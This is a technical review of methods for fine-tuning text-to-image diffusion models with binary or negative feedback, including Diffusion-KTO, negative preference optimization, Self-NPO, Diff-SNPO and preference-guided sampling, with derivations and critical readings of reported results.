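### Turning pairs into binary labels

Li and colleagues derived binary labels for their experiments from the pairs in version 2 of Pick-a-Pic. They counted an image as desirable if a user had preferred it at least once, and as undesirable otherwise. This gave 237,530 desirable and 690,538 undesirable images. A stricter rule, which counted only images that had won every comparison as desirable, worked less well.

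Converting comparisons into labels for single images discards the information about what each image was compared with. If both pictures of the pianist have mangled hands, the one with seven fingers is labelled desirable because it was preferred to the one with nine. The lighthouse picture with the cooler light is labelled undesirable, although nothing is wrong with it. Because the Pick-a-Pic application replaced each rejected image with a new one, an image labelled undesirable has usually been in only one comparison, which it lost.

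These experiments show that the method can work without information about which images were compared. They don't test the main advantage of binary labels, because the converted labels contain no judgement of an image on its own.

The two images in a pair also share a prompt. Once the images are separated, a feature that is common in prompts with many rejections may become associated with the undesirable label, even if no one disliked that feature.

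### Why most of the training uses desirable images

During training, Li and colleagues drew 80% of the images from the desirable set, the ratio that worked best in their tests. Since that set is much smaller than the undesirable one, they were about 12 times as likely to draw a given desirable image as a given undesirable image. They trained for 10,000 updates on four GPUs, with two images per GPU in each update. Taken at face value, these figures imply 80,000 draws, about 16,000 of them undesirable images, so most of the rejected images in the dataset were never used in training.

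This ratio matters because separate labels don't remove the conflict between the gradients of wanted and unwanted images. For the three outcomes that had the same Diffusion-DPO loss earlier, the table gives the average utility when $\beta=2000$ and $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is zero. Higher utility is better.

| Relative error, desirable | Relative error, undesirable | Utility with 50% desirable | Utility with 80% desirable |
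|---|---|---|---|
| −0.0002 | +0.0003 | 0.562 | 0.555 |
| +0.0003 | +0.0008 | 0.558 | 0.478 |
| −0.0008 | −0.0003 | 0.558 | 0.637 |

When desirable and undesirable images are sampled equally, the middle outcome scores almost as well as the first, even though the model has become worse at denoising the images people liked. When 80% of the sampled images are desirable, that outcome scores far worse. The protection comes largely from the sampling ratio. A developer could also change this balance in other ways, such as by giving the dispreferred image in a pair less weight, as Fu and colleagues did.

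### Results for Diffusion-KTO

For the human test, Li and colleagues used 100 prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark and collected 300 responses from paid workers, who chose between two images without knowing which model had made them. The automatic scores in the table use Pick-a-Pic prompts. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons that Diffusion-KTO won, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the base model.

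| Opponent | People | Aesthetic score | PickScore | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no fine-tuning | 75 | 86.0 | 85.2 | 62.0 |
| preferred images only | 72 | 56.4 | 72.8 | 64.8 |
| all images, with the label in the prompt | – | 50.6 | 73.6 | 62.8 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 69 | 74.2 | 61.8 | 53.2 |

The method in the third row puts "good image" or "bad image" in front of each prompt and fine-tunes the model as usual on all the images, so it uses the rejected images without training the model to increase its error on them. It matched Diffusion-KTO on aesthetics but not on PickScore.

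The table omits ImageReward and HPSv2 because the paper reports their results inconsistently. Diffusion-KTO beat Diffusion-DPO in 78.4% of comparisons scored by one of them and only 51.6% scored by the other, but which figure belongs to which scorer differs between the paper's text and its results table.

People preferred Diffusion-KTO to Diffusion-DPO by too large a margin to be chance, even if the 300 responses were divided among the three comparisons. But Diffusion-DPO is a weak baseline on this base model, so the 72% win rate against training on preferred images alone is better evidence about the value of the negatives. Diffusion-KTO also differs from that second baseline in its utility function and its use of a reference model. Training a version of Diffusion-KTO only on desirable images would separate the effect of the negatives from the effects of these other differences.

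Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where their model beat Diffusion-DPO in 67.4% of comparisons by PickScore and matched it on CLIP. They did not test SDXL, where four-fifths of the training would have used the kind of images that tend to make that model worse.

A model trained on binary labels also learns to produce whatever users happened to like. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, an automatic checker flagged 4.4% of the original model's images as not safe for work, compared with 5.4% of Diffusion-KTO's and 5.8% of Diffusion-DPO's.

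### Why raising the error has no stopping point

Sometimes a developer has only bad images, such as faulty outputs that users have reported. Ordinary training minimises the denoising error, which cannot fall below zero. The obvious way to learn from bad images, reversing this training to maximise the error on them, has no endpoint because the error can grow without limit.

The squared error makes this worse. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the predicted and the true noise, and suppose that training could adjust the prediction directly. Maximising $\|\delta\|^2$ with step size $\eta$ changes the difference to

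$$\delta\leftarrow(1+2\eta)\,\delta$$

so each step is larger than the last. With $\eta=0.05$, the difference grows by 10% per step. After 50 steps it is 117 times as long, and the squared error is nearly 14,000 times as large. A real network changes its predictions only through shared weights, which makes the growth less regular, but nothing in the loss opposes it. Ordinary training does the reverse, since its steps shrink as the prediction approaches the true noise.

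*Self-NPO* (2025) avoids this problem by training a second model on poor images with the ordinary denoising loss, which does have a minimum. It then subtracts that model's prediction during sampling.

Training a single model on bad images requires a push that fades as the error rises, which the loss for undesirable images in Diffusion-KTO provides. Let $z=\tfrac{\beta}{2}\Delta+Q_{\text{ref}}$ be the value inside $\sigma$. The push is proportional to the slope of $\sigma$, which is 0.25 at $z=0$, 0.045 at 3 and 0.002 at 6. With $\beta=5000$ and a reference point of zero, $z$ reaches 3 when the relative error $\Delta$ is only 0.0012. The raw gradient still grows with the error, but the slope shrinks much faster, so their product goes to zero. The loss approaches its lower limit of −1 but never reaches it, so training slows down without arriving at a target.

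### Negative preference optimization

The theory of such losses comes mainly from work on language models. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studied unlearning, which aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain texts. Many earlier methods used gradient ascent to maximise the prediction loss on those texts. Zhang and colleagues found that this improved forgetting for a short time, but then the model began to write gibberish.

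Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), is the DPO loss without the preferred answer:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The ratio cannot fall below zero, so the loss cannot either. The loss's gradient is the gradient of plain ascent multiplied by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the unwanted answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. In the table, $z$ is $\beta$ times the drop in the answer's log-probability, which corresponds to $z$ in the image loss when the reference point is zero.

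| $z$ | Weight in plain ascent | Weight in NPO | Slope of $\sigma$ in KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (unwanted output now more likely) | 1 | 1.91 | 0.045 |
| 0 (start of training) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

Once an unwanted output has become less likely, the two bounded losses reduce its weight at about the same rate. But if training on other examples has made the output more likely (top row), NPO nearly doubles its weight, while the KTO loss gives it almost none.

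Zhang and colleagues prove that the fading weight slows the damage. With plain ascent, the distance between the model's trained and original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps, while with NPO it keeps growing but only with the logarithm of that number. The proof covers logistic regression, a simple classifier without hidden layers, with no more examples to forget than input dimensions and with inputs nearly at right angles to each other.

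They also experimented with a 7-billion-parameter language model that had learned the biographies of 200 fictional authors. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent reached its best result at the sixth update and then quickly got worse. When the task was to forget 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the biographies to keep met the benchmark's standard for forgetting while leaving the model largely useful. KTO was among the methods that fell short.

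Increasing the weight of that ordinary training from 0 to 2 kept the model more useful, as expected, but surprisingly also improved forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the good examples preserve the form of a sensible answer while NPO removes the facts. At a weight of 5, forgetting got worse again.

The argument about the fading weight also applies to diffusion models, because it depends only on the shape of the loss. But the theorem does not apply, because noisy copies of different images are far from being at right angles, especially at high noise levels, and because the gradient of a squared error keeps growing, unlike the gradient in logistic regression.

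Diffusion models have a further problem, because the weighted denoising error is only an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood. Lowering this bound for a good image guarantees the image at least a certain likelihood, but raising it for a bad image does not guarantee that the image becomes less likely. Training on negative examples therefore relies on a weaker approximation than training on positive ones.

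### Where the removed probability goes

A fading push limits how far training moves the model, but it doesn't set the direction. Suppose a developer trains against pictures of six-fingered hands. The model could draw five fingers, hide the hands behind the subject's back or fill that part of the picture with noise. All three make the rejected images less likely, and a loss computed only on those images doesn't distinguish between the three outcomes. The same problem arises with the denoising error at every step, because predictions equally far from the true noise have the same error, whether or not they lead to a good picture. Diffusion-KTO's reference point doesn't help, because it is a single number for the whole batch.

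Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, start by choosing where the probability should go. Let $p(\text{bad}\mid x,c)$ be the chance that output $x$ is unacceptable for prompt $c$. By Bayes' theorem, the reference model's distribution over acceptable outputs is

$$q(x\mid c)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,\big(1-p(\text{bad}\mid x,c)\big)$$

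This is the reference distribution with the rejected outputs removed and the rest scaled up in proportion. Fitting a model to it means maximising the average of $\log p_\theta$ under $q$. The 1 in the brackets gives the average over everything the reference model produces, which equals a negative divergence plus a constant, and the second term subtracts the average over rejected outputs. The objective becomes

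$$\max_\theta\;-\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta\big)$$

The divergence runs from the reference model to the trained one, the opposite direction from the penalty in DPO. It penalises the trained model for losing anything the reference model could produce.

The derivation also gives the right value of $\beta$, which is 1 divided by the share of the reference model's outputs that are bad. Suppose that 30% of its pictures have six-fingered hands. Then the right value is 3.33, and the objective has these solutions:

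| Picture | Reference model | $\beta=3.33$ | $\beta=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| well-drawn hands | 60% | 86% | 75% |
| hands out of view | 10% | 14% | 12.5% |
| six-fingered hands | 30% | 0% | 12.5% |

If $\beta$ is larger than the right value, the model still produces some of the bad pictures. If it is smaller, the objective has no maximum, because the gain from making bad pictures ever rarer exceeds the penalty, and training diverges as in plain ascent. Even at the right value, the share of pictures with hidden hands goes up, because the method shifts probability to whatever the labels did not reject, including faults nobody has labelled.

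The experiments support the theory that the penalty must be strong enough. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained on rejected actions alone in simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk. This worked with $\beta$ above about 1, but training without the penalty could quickly collapse. When they trained on accepted actions alone, $\beta$ made little difference. A small language model learned faster from accepted and rejected answers together than from either kind alone.

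The effect was largest on a robot-stacking task. The dataset had 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them bad, and only the first 40,000 had labels for accepted and rejected moves. Imitating all the recordings kept the model close to the data, as the divergence term requires.

| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| imitation of all recordings | 24 |
| accepted moves only | 27 |
| imitation and accepted moves | 26 |
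| imitation and rejected moves | 77 |
| all three | 93 |

Here the rejected moves added far more than the accepted ones, because imitation alone reproduces the bad attempts. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they built the dataset to make this effect strong and that it may be weaker in more natural settings.

The same choice of target works for images, since it requires only Bayes' theorem, but training toward it is harder. Abdolmaleki and colleagues warn that learning from negatives needs a good estimate of the divergence, ideally from an exact formula, or else from enough samples from the reference model. Developers can calculate the divergence exactly, word by word, for a language model, but not for a diffusion model. They could approximate it by generating images with the reference model and applying the ordinary denoising loss to them, though the sampling requires extra computation.

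### EruDiff's training on failures

*ERUDIFF* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the KTO loss for undesirable images to a modern text-to-image model, without using any desirable images. The aim is for the model to get facts right when a prompt only implies them. For example, a model may draw a golden snub-nosed monkey correctly when the prompt names it, but fail when the prompt asks for a monkey from China with a blue face and golden fur.

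Each training iteration updates the weights twice. The first update uses only text, and trains the model so that its images for an implicit prompt match the distribution of images the frozen original makes for the explicit version. In a fifth of these first updates, the model instead learns to match the original on the same prompt, to prevent forgetting. The second update draws a failed image and applies the loss $-\sigma(\tfrac{\beta}{2}\Delta+Q_{\text{ref}})$, with the reference point $Q_{\text{ref}}$ calculated as in Diffusion-KTO.

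Guo and colleagues generated 1,000 images with the original model and scored them with SciScore, a reward model that estimates whether a picture shows the correct scientific outcome. They counted images that scored below the average as failures. An image only slightly worse than average can therefore be a failure, much as a dispreferred image can be good. The failures came from explicit prompts according to the main text, but from implicit ones according to the appendix.

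The table gives SciScores for FLUX.1-dev on two sets of test prompts. The first set has the same style as the training prompts, and the second describes more varied scenes.

| FLUX.1-dev with | Same style | Varied scenes |
|---|---|---|
| no fine-tuning | 23.31 | 27.54 |
| prompts rewritten by GPT-4o | 32.90 | 33.19 |
| fine-tuning on correct images | 28.64 | 30.01 |
| distribution matching only | 31.99 | 32.82 |
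| matching and failures chosen by SciScore | 33.70 | 34.54 |
| matching and failures chosen by CLIPScore | 32.93 | 33.44 |
| matching, failures and good images | 33.83 | 34.19 |

Distribution matching produced most of the improvement. Using the failures added about 1.7 points on each set, enough to put the method ahead of rewriting the prompts. Some of that gain may reflect quirks of SciScore, which was used both to select the failures and to score the results. When the failures were selected with CLIPScore, a general measure of fit between text and image, the gain was 0.9 points on one set and 0.6 on the other. These smaller figures are the better estimate of what negative examples added here, though they have no error bars.

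Adding good images to the KTO step raised one score slightly and lowered the other. Guo and colleagues explain that distribution matching already provides the positive examples. In a small study, seven people each answered ten questions, choosing among images from five models, and picked the full method's image 69% of the time. The study didn't include a version trained without the failures, so it doesn't measure their contribution. On WISE, a broader test of world knowledge, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.64 after training with distribution matching alone, so that result doesn't measure it either.

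EruDiff as a whole does not learn from bad images alone, although its second step does. The matching step trains the model on what to draw instead and keeps it close to the original. Abdolmaleki and colleagues use the divergence term to keep their model close to the original, and Zhang and colleagues use ordinary training on retained texts. Guo and colleagues did not report results from training on the failures without the matching step, which would show whether the fading push is enough to keep an image model intact.

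## Using a model of bad images to guide generation

The losses described so far train the image model itself to avoid bad images. A developer can instead leave that model unchanged, train a copy of it to make bad images, and steer away from the copy's predictions during sampling. Guidance already subtracts the prediction of a negative branch at every step, so the copy can serve as that branch.

*Diffusion-NPO* (Wang, Shui and colleagues, 2025) trains the second model by reversing the preferences. With a dataset of image pairs, it swaps the preferred and dispreferred images and runs Diffusion-DPO as usual. With a reward model that scores images between 0 and 1, it trains on 1 minus the score. Neither option needs new data. "NPO" stands for negative preference optimization here, but it is also the name of the unlearning loss described earlier and of a Nash-equilibrium method from May 2026.

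### Why preference training gets little help from guidance

Diffusion-DPO trains one set of weights, which guidance uses to make predictions both with the prompt and with an empty prompt. Training therefore tends to move both predictions toward preferred images. Guidance amplifies only the difference between them, not the change they share.

Suppose fine-tuning changes the positive branch by a small amount $d$. With $\omega=6.5$, the guided prediction is 7.5 times the positive branch minus 6.5 times the negative one, so it changes by $7.5d$ minus 6.5 times any change in the negative branch.

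| Change in the negative branch | Change in the guided prediction |
|---|---|
| $d$ (same as the positive branch) | $d$ |
| $0.6d$ | $3.6d$ |
| none | $7.5d$ |
| $-d$ | $14d$ |

There is some evidence that ordinary Diffusion-DPO is close to the top row. Tee and colleagues measured how often the empty-prompt branch favoured the dispreferred image of a pair, relative to the reference model. After Diffusion-DPO it did so in only 31.9% of pairs, so the branch that guidance subtracts had usually learned to favour the preferred image too.

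Wang and colleagues first tested their idea without any new training. They generated images with a DPO-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 in two ways, using the same random seeds. One version used the tuned model for both the positive and negative branches. The other replaced the model in the negative branch with a blend of 60% tuned weights and 40% original weights. They scored the images with HPSv2, ImageReward, PickScore and an aesthetic model, and report a significant improvement with the blend.

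To see what the blend does, write $\theta$ for the original weights and $\eta$ for the change that preference training made to them. Then

$$0.6\,(\theta+\eta)+0.4\,\theta=\theta+0.6\,\eta=(\theta+\eta)-0.4\,\eta$$

The negative branch is the tuned model with 40% of its preference training undone. Wang and colleagues treat the term $-0.4\,\eta$ as a rough substitute for training on reversed preferences, but the blended model was never trained on bad images as such. If the predictions change roughly in proportion to the weights, this method corresponds to the second row of the table, and the test may show only that amplifying the effect of Diffusion-DPO about 3.6 times helps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that blending can only move the weights back along the line between the untuned and tuned models, whereas training on reversed preferences can also change them in other directions.

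Using the original model as the whole negative branch, as in the third row, worked worse. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it lowered the tuned model's ImageReward score from 0.27 to 0.13, although PickScore rose slightly. On SDXL, the images were blurry and scored 0.45, below untuned SDXL's 0.62. Wang and colleagues attribute the worse results to the gap between the two models' predictions.

### Why the two models must stay similar

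Such a gap is dangerous because guidance multiplies both predictions by large numbers and relies on most of the result cancelling. Take the extreme case, in which the two predictions each have a variance of 1 but are independent. The variance of the guided prediction is then the sum of the squared weights:

$$(\omega+1)^2+\omega^2=2\omega^2+2\omega+1$$

At $\omega=6.5$ this is 98.5. The sampler expects noise with a variance near 1, so it would subtract noise that is typically about ten times too large. Two predictions with a correlation of $\rho$ give a variance of $1+2\omega(\omega+1)(1-\rho)$, which at the same guidance strength takes these values:

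| Correlation between the predictions | Variance after guidance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5 |
| 0.9 | 10.8 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 |

Real models are far from independent, because they receive the same noisy image and their outputs depend mostly on it. But even a correlation of 0.99 doubles the variance, so a small divergence between two models can cause problems, and training them in opposite directions makes them more likely to diverge.

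Wang and colleagues deal with this by merging weights. Let $\delta$ be the change that training on reversed preferences makes to the original weights. The positive branch uses $\theta+\eta$, and the negative branch uses

$$\theta_{\text{neg}}=\theta+\alpha\,\eta+\gamma\,\delta,\qquad 0\le\alpha,\gamma\le1$$

With $\alpha=\gamma=1$, the two branches share everything learned in ordinary preference training and differ only by $\delta$. With $\alpha=0$, they differ by both $\eta$ and $\delta$, which gives the strongest contrast and the lowest correlation. Wang and colleagues report that the method has no effect if the branches are too similar and produces blurred or unnatural images if they differ too much.

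The best $\alpha$ also depends on which score is used. With DreamShaper, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on high-quality images, $\alpha=1$ raised ImageReward from 0.71 to 0.74 and the aesthetic score from 6.09 to 6.17. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.6 raised the aesthetic score much further, to 6.50, but ImageReward fell to 0.66, below the 0.71 reached without the negative model.

### What the negative model added

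In the main results of *Diffusion-NPO*, Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned with Diffusion-DPO scored 0.11 on ImageReward with ordinary guidance and 0.31 with the negative model. For SDXL tuned the same way, the score rose from 0.88 to 0.92.

The gain on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is probably overstated. In the appendix to the same paper, the tuned model scores 0.26 or 0.27 without the negative model, and *Self-NPO* reports 0.27 for the released weights. Against those baselines, the improvement is only about 0.05.

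The appendix also compares adding a negative model with training Diffusion-DPO for longer. This is a useful test because a second model doubles the amount of training. Each negative model in this table had 2,000 updates of its own.

| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPSv2 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, 2,000 updates | 27.17 | 21.00 | 0.26 |
| with negative model | 27.46 | 21.47 | 0.31 |
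| Diffusion-DPO, 4,000 updates | 27.21 | 21.06 | 0.27 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 14,000 updates | 27.37 | 21.19 | 0.40 |
| with negative model | 27.65 | 21.59 | 0.41 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 20,000 updates | 27.10 | 21.05 | 0.32 |

With 4,000 updates in total, training two models beat training one on every score. On HPSv2 and PickScore, extra Diffusion-DPO training never matched the two-model results. But longer training raised ImageReward well above what the negative model achieved after 2,000 updates, and adding the negative model at 14,000 updates made almost no difference to that score.

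Another group, Tee and colleagues, tested the method on SDXL. Adding the negative model left ImageReward unchanged at 0.98 but raised HPSv2 slightly, from 28.09 ± 0.03 to 28.30 ± 0.08.

Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, found that images guided by a negative model may fit their prompts less well. They added the negative model to SDXL without any other tuning and compared it with plain SDXL on Pick-a-Pic prompts. The guided images won 59.2% of comparisons by HPSv2 but only 37.5% by CLIP, which measures fit to the prompt. Adding the negative model to DPO-tuned SDXL also lowered the CLIP win rate, from 61.6% to 57.8%, while the other five scores improved.

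Wang and colleagues asked only fifteen volunteers to judge the images. They cast 750 votes on pairs of images from three models. They noticed the most improvement in fine detail, but also better colour and lighting and somewhat better composition.

It isn't clear how much the choice of bad images matters. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the prompts during training so that they no longer matched the images, the HPSv2 score fell slightly, from 27.60 to 27.52. When they blurred or otherwise degraded the dispreferred images, it rose to 27.63. ImageReward rose a little in both cases. These differences are very small, so a negative model may not need human judgements.

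### Self-NPO and negatives without labels

*Self-NPO* uses a model that has been made worse at generating images in place of one trained on human dislikes, assuming that people usually dislike images with blurred details or broken structures. The model must be only mildly degraded, because a negative model that is bad in an arbitrary way would lose its correlation with the positive one.

The method trains a copy of the model, the negative model, on deliberately bad images that the original generates with a negative guidance strength ($\omega=-5$ by default). In the usual guidance formula, this gives the prompt's prediction a weight of −4 and the empty prompt's prediction a weight of 5, so the sampler moves away from the prompt. Because the bad images come from the original model, the negative model should stay fairly close to it.

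Generating complete images for training would take a lot of computation. The method therefore shortens the process at both ends:

1. It takes a real captioned image and adds noise, which replaces the early part of sampling.
2. It removes some of the noise with at most five of the usual 25 sampling steps, using the negative guidance.
3. From there it estimates the finished image in a single calculation.
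4. It adds fresh noise to the partly denoised image and trains the copy to predict the estimate.

Like any single-step prediction, the estimate is smoother than a real sample, so adding the fresh noise to it would give the model inputs unlike those it receives during sampling. The method adds the noise to the partly denoised image instead, and the paper proves that the training target is then the same on average as with complete samples. The sampling model's weights are a slowly moving average of the copy's, so the training images gradually get worse as the copy does.

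The method uses no preference labels or reward model, but it starts from 500,000 real captioned images from the LAION dataset. Training took about half an hour on four GPUs for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and slightly longer for SDXL. SDXL training used only 200 updates of 40 images each, so at most 8,000 images.

The table compares the two kinds of negative model, using DPO-tuned models for the positive branch in every row.

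| Base model and negative branch | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary | 21.12 | 0.27 | 5.65 |
| with reversed preferences | 21.58 | 0.31 | 5.76 |
| with Self-NPO | 21.34 | 0.41 | 5.71 |
| SDXL, ordinary | 22.57 | 0.86 | 6.10 |
| with reversed preferences | 22.69 | 0.92 | 6.11 |
| with Self-NPO | 22.67 | 0.88 | 6.18 |

Reversed preferences did better on PickScore for both models, which is unsurprising because PickScore was trained on the same dataset. For each base model, each method did better on one of the other two scores. Another setting for the reversed-preference model raised its ImageReward on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 0.35, still below the score without labels.

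Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from subtracting the predictions of a generally worse model, and using human rejections further improves only some scores. The paper concedes that a method without labels may ultimately improve images less. Such a method also seems unlikely to help with a fault that people notice but that weakening the model doesn't make more common.

### CHATS and Diff-SNPO

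Diffusion-NPO trains its two models separately and merges them afterwards, so neither learns to work with the other. CHATS, which another group introduced in 2025, trains a positive and a negative model together with one contrastive objective. According to Tee and colleagues, CHATS blends the two signals during sampling by perturbing the prompt embedding instead of merging weights. It still needs two sets of weights, and on one GPU it produced 0.11 images per second, compared with 0.27 for Diffusion-NPO.

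Tee and colleagues argue that one network is enough. Guidance already runs the network twice, with and without the prompt, so their method, Diff-SNPO, trains it to have opposite preferences in the two cases. The preferred image is the winner in training examples that include the prompt, but a random share of examples have an empty prompt and the dispreferred image as the winner.

In the simplest version, both cases use the Diffusion-DPO loss. With $D^w$ and $D^l$ again standing for the scaled relative errors on the preferred and dispreferred images, the losses are

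$$L_{\text{prompt}}=-\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,[D^w-D^l]\big),\qquad L_{\text{empty}}=-\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,[D^l-D^w]\big)$$

This version's images grew blurrier as training went on, losing contrast and fine detail. Tee and colleagues suggest two causes. First, Diffusion-DPO can widen the margin by making both images less likely, as described earlier, and they found that the likelihood of preferred images did fall during training. Second, the two cases require opposite changes on the same images but share nearly all their weights. Tee and colleagues think the network therefore averages the two, and averaging sharp pictures blurs them.

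The averaging part is plausible but wasn't tested separately. Wang and colleagues saw blurring when two separate models diverged too much, and the same could happen between two branches of one network.

The repair is to use the bounded loss described earlier, with its function $M$ applied to the losing image's error:

$$L_{\text{prompt}}=-\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,[D^w-M(D^l)]\big),\qquad L_{\text{empty}}=-\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,[D^l-M(D^w)]\big)$$

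The bound protects the preferred images most directly in the empty-prompt loss. Without the bound, training could keep lowering this loss by making the network worse at denoising these images, and the damage would spread through the shared weights to the prompt branch. The bound limits the damage because worse denoising soon stops lowering the loss.

Tee and colleagues give good evidence that bounding the loss works. Setting the mixing weight $\kappa$ to 1 recovers the simple loss, and at that value both HPSv2 and the aesthetic score dropped sharply. The scores barely changed across the smaller values they tried. With the bound, the likelihood of preferred images rose steadily and the blurring disappeared. Changing $\beta$ from 1,000 to 3,000 had little effect.

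In the published paper, equations 9, 14 and 22 appear to lack the minus sign before $\beta$ that equation 18 has. Equation 22 is the final Diff-SNPO loss, and as printed it would train the prompt branch toward dispreferred images and the empty-prompt branch toward preferred ones. This is presumably a printing error, since the models improved, but anyone implementing the method would need to check the signs.

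### What one network saves

Using a single network halves the time and memory needed for each training step. With the same batch size, Diff-SNPO took 12.25 seconds per step and 44.2 GB of memory, while Diffusion-NPO needed that much for each of its two models. Diff-SNPO's single network can also process both branches in parallel, which let it generate 0.48 images per second.

Tee and colleagues estimate that Diff-SNPO takes 79 GPU hours in total on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 412 for Diffusion-NPO. On SDXL, the estimates are 498 and 3,184. Using one network instead of two accounts for only a factor of two in these savings. The rest comes from a shorter training run, and they didn't report how Diffusion-NPO performs when trained for an equally short time.

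### How well the negative branch tells good images from bad

In theory, a negative branch should assign a higher likelihood to dispreferred images than to preferred ones. Negative accuracy is the share of pairs for which it does, measured relative to the reference model. The last column of the table gives the loss on reversed pairs. A branch that assigned a 50% probability to each ordering of every pair would have an accuracy of about 50% and a loss of 0.693.

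| Method | Negative accuracy | Loss on reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 31.9% | 0.759 |
| bounded DPO | 32.0% | 0.805 |
| Diffusion-NPO, before merging | 63.8% | 0.648 |
| Diffusion-NPO, after merging | 52.3% | 0.703 |
| Diff-SNPO | 57.5% | 0.668 |

Merging removes most of what the negative model learned about people's dislikes. The merged model is barely better than chance by accuracy and slightly worse than chance by loss. Diff-SNPO does better than the merged model but not as well as the separate negative model.

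However, merging also raised HPSv2, so the model that best recognised bad images was not the one that guided best. The variance formula suggests that a negative branch also has to resemble the positive one, and accuracy doesn't measure that resemblance. Tee and colleagues say that accuracy is not a definitive measure of performance. The merged model's weaker preference for good images, compared with the positive branch, probably helps more than its ability to recognise the images people rejected. The positive branch's accuracy on the same reversed test would be well below 50%.

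### Whether Diff-SNPO makes better images

Tee and colleagues tested all the methods on Pick-a-Pic prompts with four random seeds. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Base model | Method | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion-DPO | 26.55 ± 0.04 | 0.30 ± 0.07 |
| | bounded DPO | 26.64 ± 0.16 | 0.32 ± 0.11 |
| | Diffusion-NPO | 26.92 ± 0.05 | 0.38 ± 0.09 |
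| | CHATS | 27.20 ± 0.16 | 0.30 ± 0.07 |
| | Diff-SNPO | 27.23 ± 0.07 | 0.69 ± 0.07 |
| SDXL | Diffusion-DPO | 28.09 ± 0.03 | 0.98 ± 0.07 |
| | bounded DPO | 28.13 ± 0.04 | 0.99 ± 0.05 |
| | Diffusion-NPO | 28.30 ± 0.08 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |
| | CHATS | 28.25 ± 0.10 | 1.05 ± 0.03 |
| | Diff-SNPO | 28.33 ± 0.08 | 1.01 ± 0.06 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diff-SNPO scores clearly higher than Diffusion-NPO on both measures. The comparison with bounded DPO matters more, because that method uses the same bound but does not reverse the preferences for empty prompts. ImageReward rises from 0.32 with bounded DPO to 0.69 with Diff-SNPO, so the reversed preferences account for nearly all of the gain on this model.

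On SDXL, the differences between Diff-SNPO and Diffusion-NPO are mostly within the error ranges. PickScore is almost identical, at 22.69 and 22.67. The exception is the aesthetic score, on which Diff-SNPO does worse. Compared with bounded DPO, reversing the preferences raised HPSv2 and PickScore by small but fairly clear amounts, while the change in ImageReward could easily be chance. Diff-SNPO's advantage on SDXL is therefore that it gives similar results with less computation.

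### Treating preference itself as guidance

In February 2026, Jiang and colleagues proposed a more direct use of guidance. Diffusion-NPO mixes two contrasts in one subtraction, since its branches differ both in the prompt they receive and in the preferences they learned. Jiang and colleagues keep ordinary guidance for the prompt and add a separate step for the preferences. Their method, preference-guided diffusion or PGD, treats a DPO-tuned model as the conditional prediction and the original model as the unconditional one:

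$$\hat\varepsilon=\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}+w\,(\varepsilon_{\text{DPO}}-\varepsilon_{\text{ref}})$$

At $w=0$ this is the original model, at $w=1$ it is the tuned one, and larger values exaggerate the difference between them. In the simplified calculation above, the 0.6/0.4 blend has the same effect as $w=3.6$.

Because the sampler can amplify a small change, the tuned model doesn't need much training. Jiang and colleagues used an effective learning rate about a twentieth of the original Diffusion-DPO's, which kept the tuned model close to the one it started from. They argue that this prevents overfitting. It should also keep the two predictions highly correlated without merging. Scores rose until $w$ reached about 6 and then fell, and they fell less for models trained for fewer steps.

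A second version, contrastive PGD or cPGD, moves all of the pushing away into sampling. It trains one copy of the model on preferred images and another on dispreferred images, both with the ordinary denoising loss, and combines three predictions:

$$\hat\varepsilon=\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}+w\,(\varepsilon_{+}-\varepsilon_{-})$$

Neither copy is trained to raise its error on any image, so the runaway growth and the damage to preferred images that can occur in Diffusion-DPO cannot start during training. Each copy also trains on its images without information about what they were compared with. A fault that appears equally often in both sets, such as the mangled hands in both of the pianist's portraits, should largely cancel in the subtraction, although the original model will still produce it.

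Jiang and colleagues connect this to Diffusion-DPO by putting the difference between the two copies into the DPO gradient. The result is the cPGD gradient multiplied, for each pair, by a factor that shrinks as the models learn to rank that pair correctly. cPGD lacks this factor, so it keeps learning from pairs the models already rank correctly throughout training, and the developer has to stop training early. Jiang and colleagues trained for 500 steps.

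They illustrate the argument with points in eight clusters on a plane, four good and four bad. A small model trained too long with Diffusion-DPO collapsed onto part of the good region, and they report that with a large $\beta$ both good and bad points became less likely. PGD with $w=3$ moved most of the points to the good clusters and kept their variety, but very large values of $w$ caused the collapse again. Ordinary training on the good points alone was also stable and covered all four good clusters, so this toy problem gives no reason to use the bad points.

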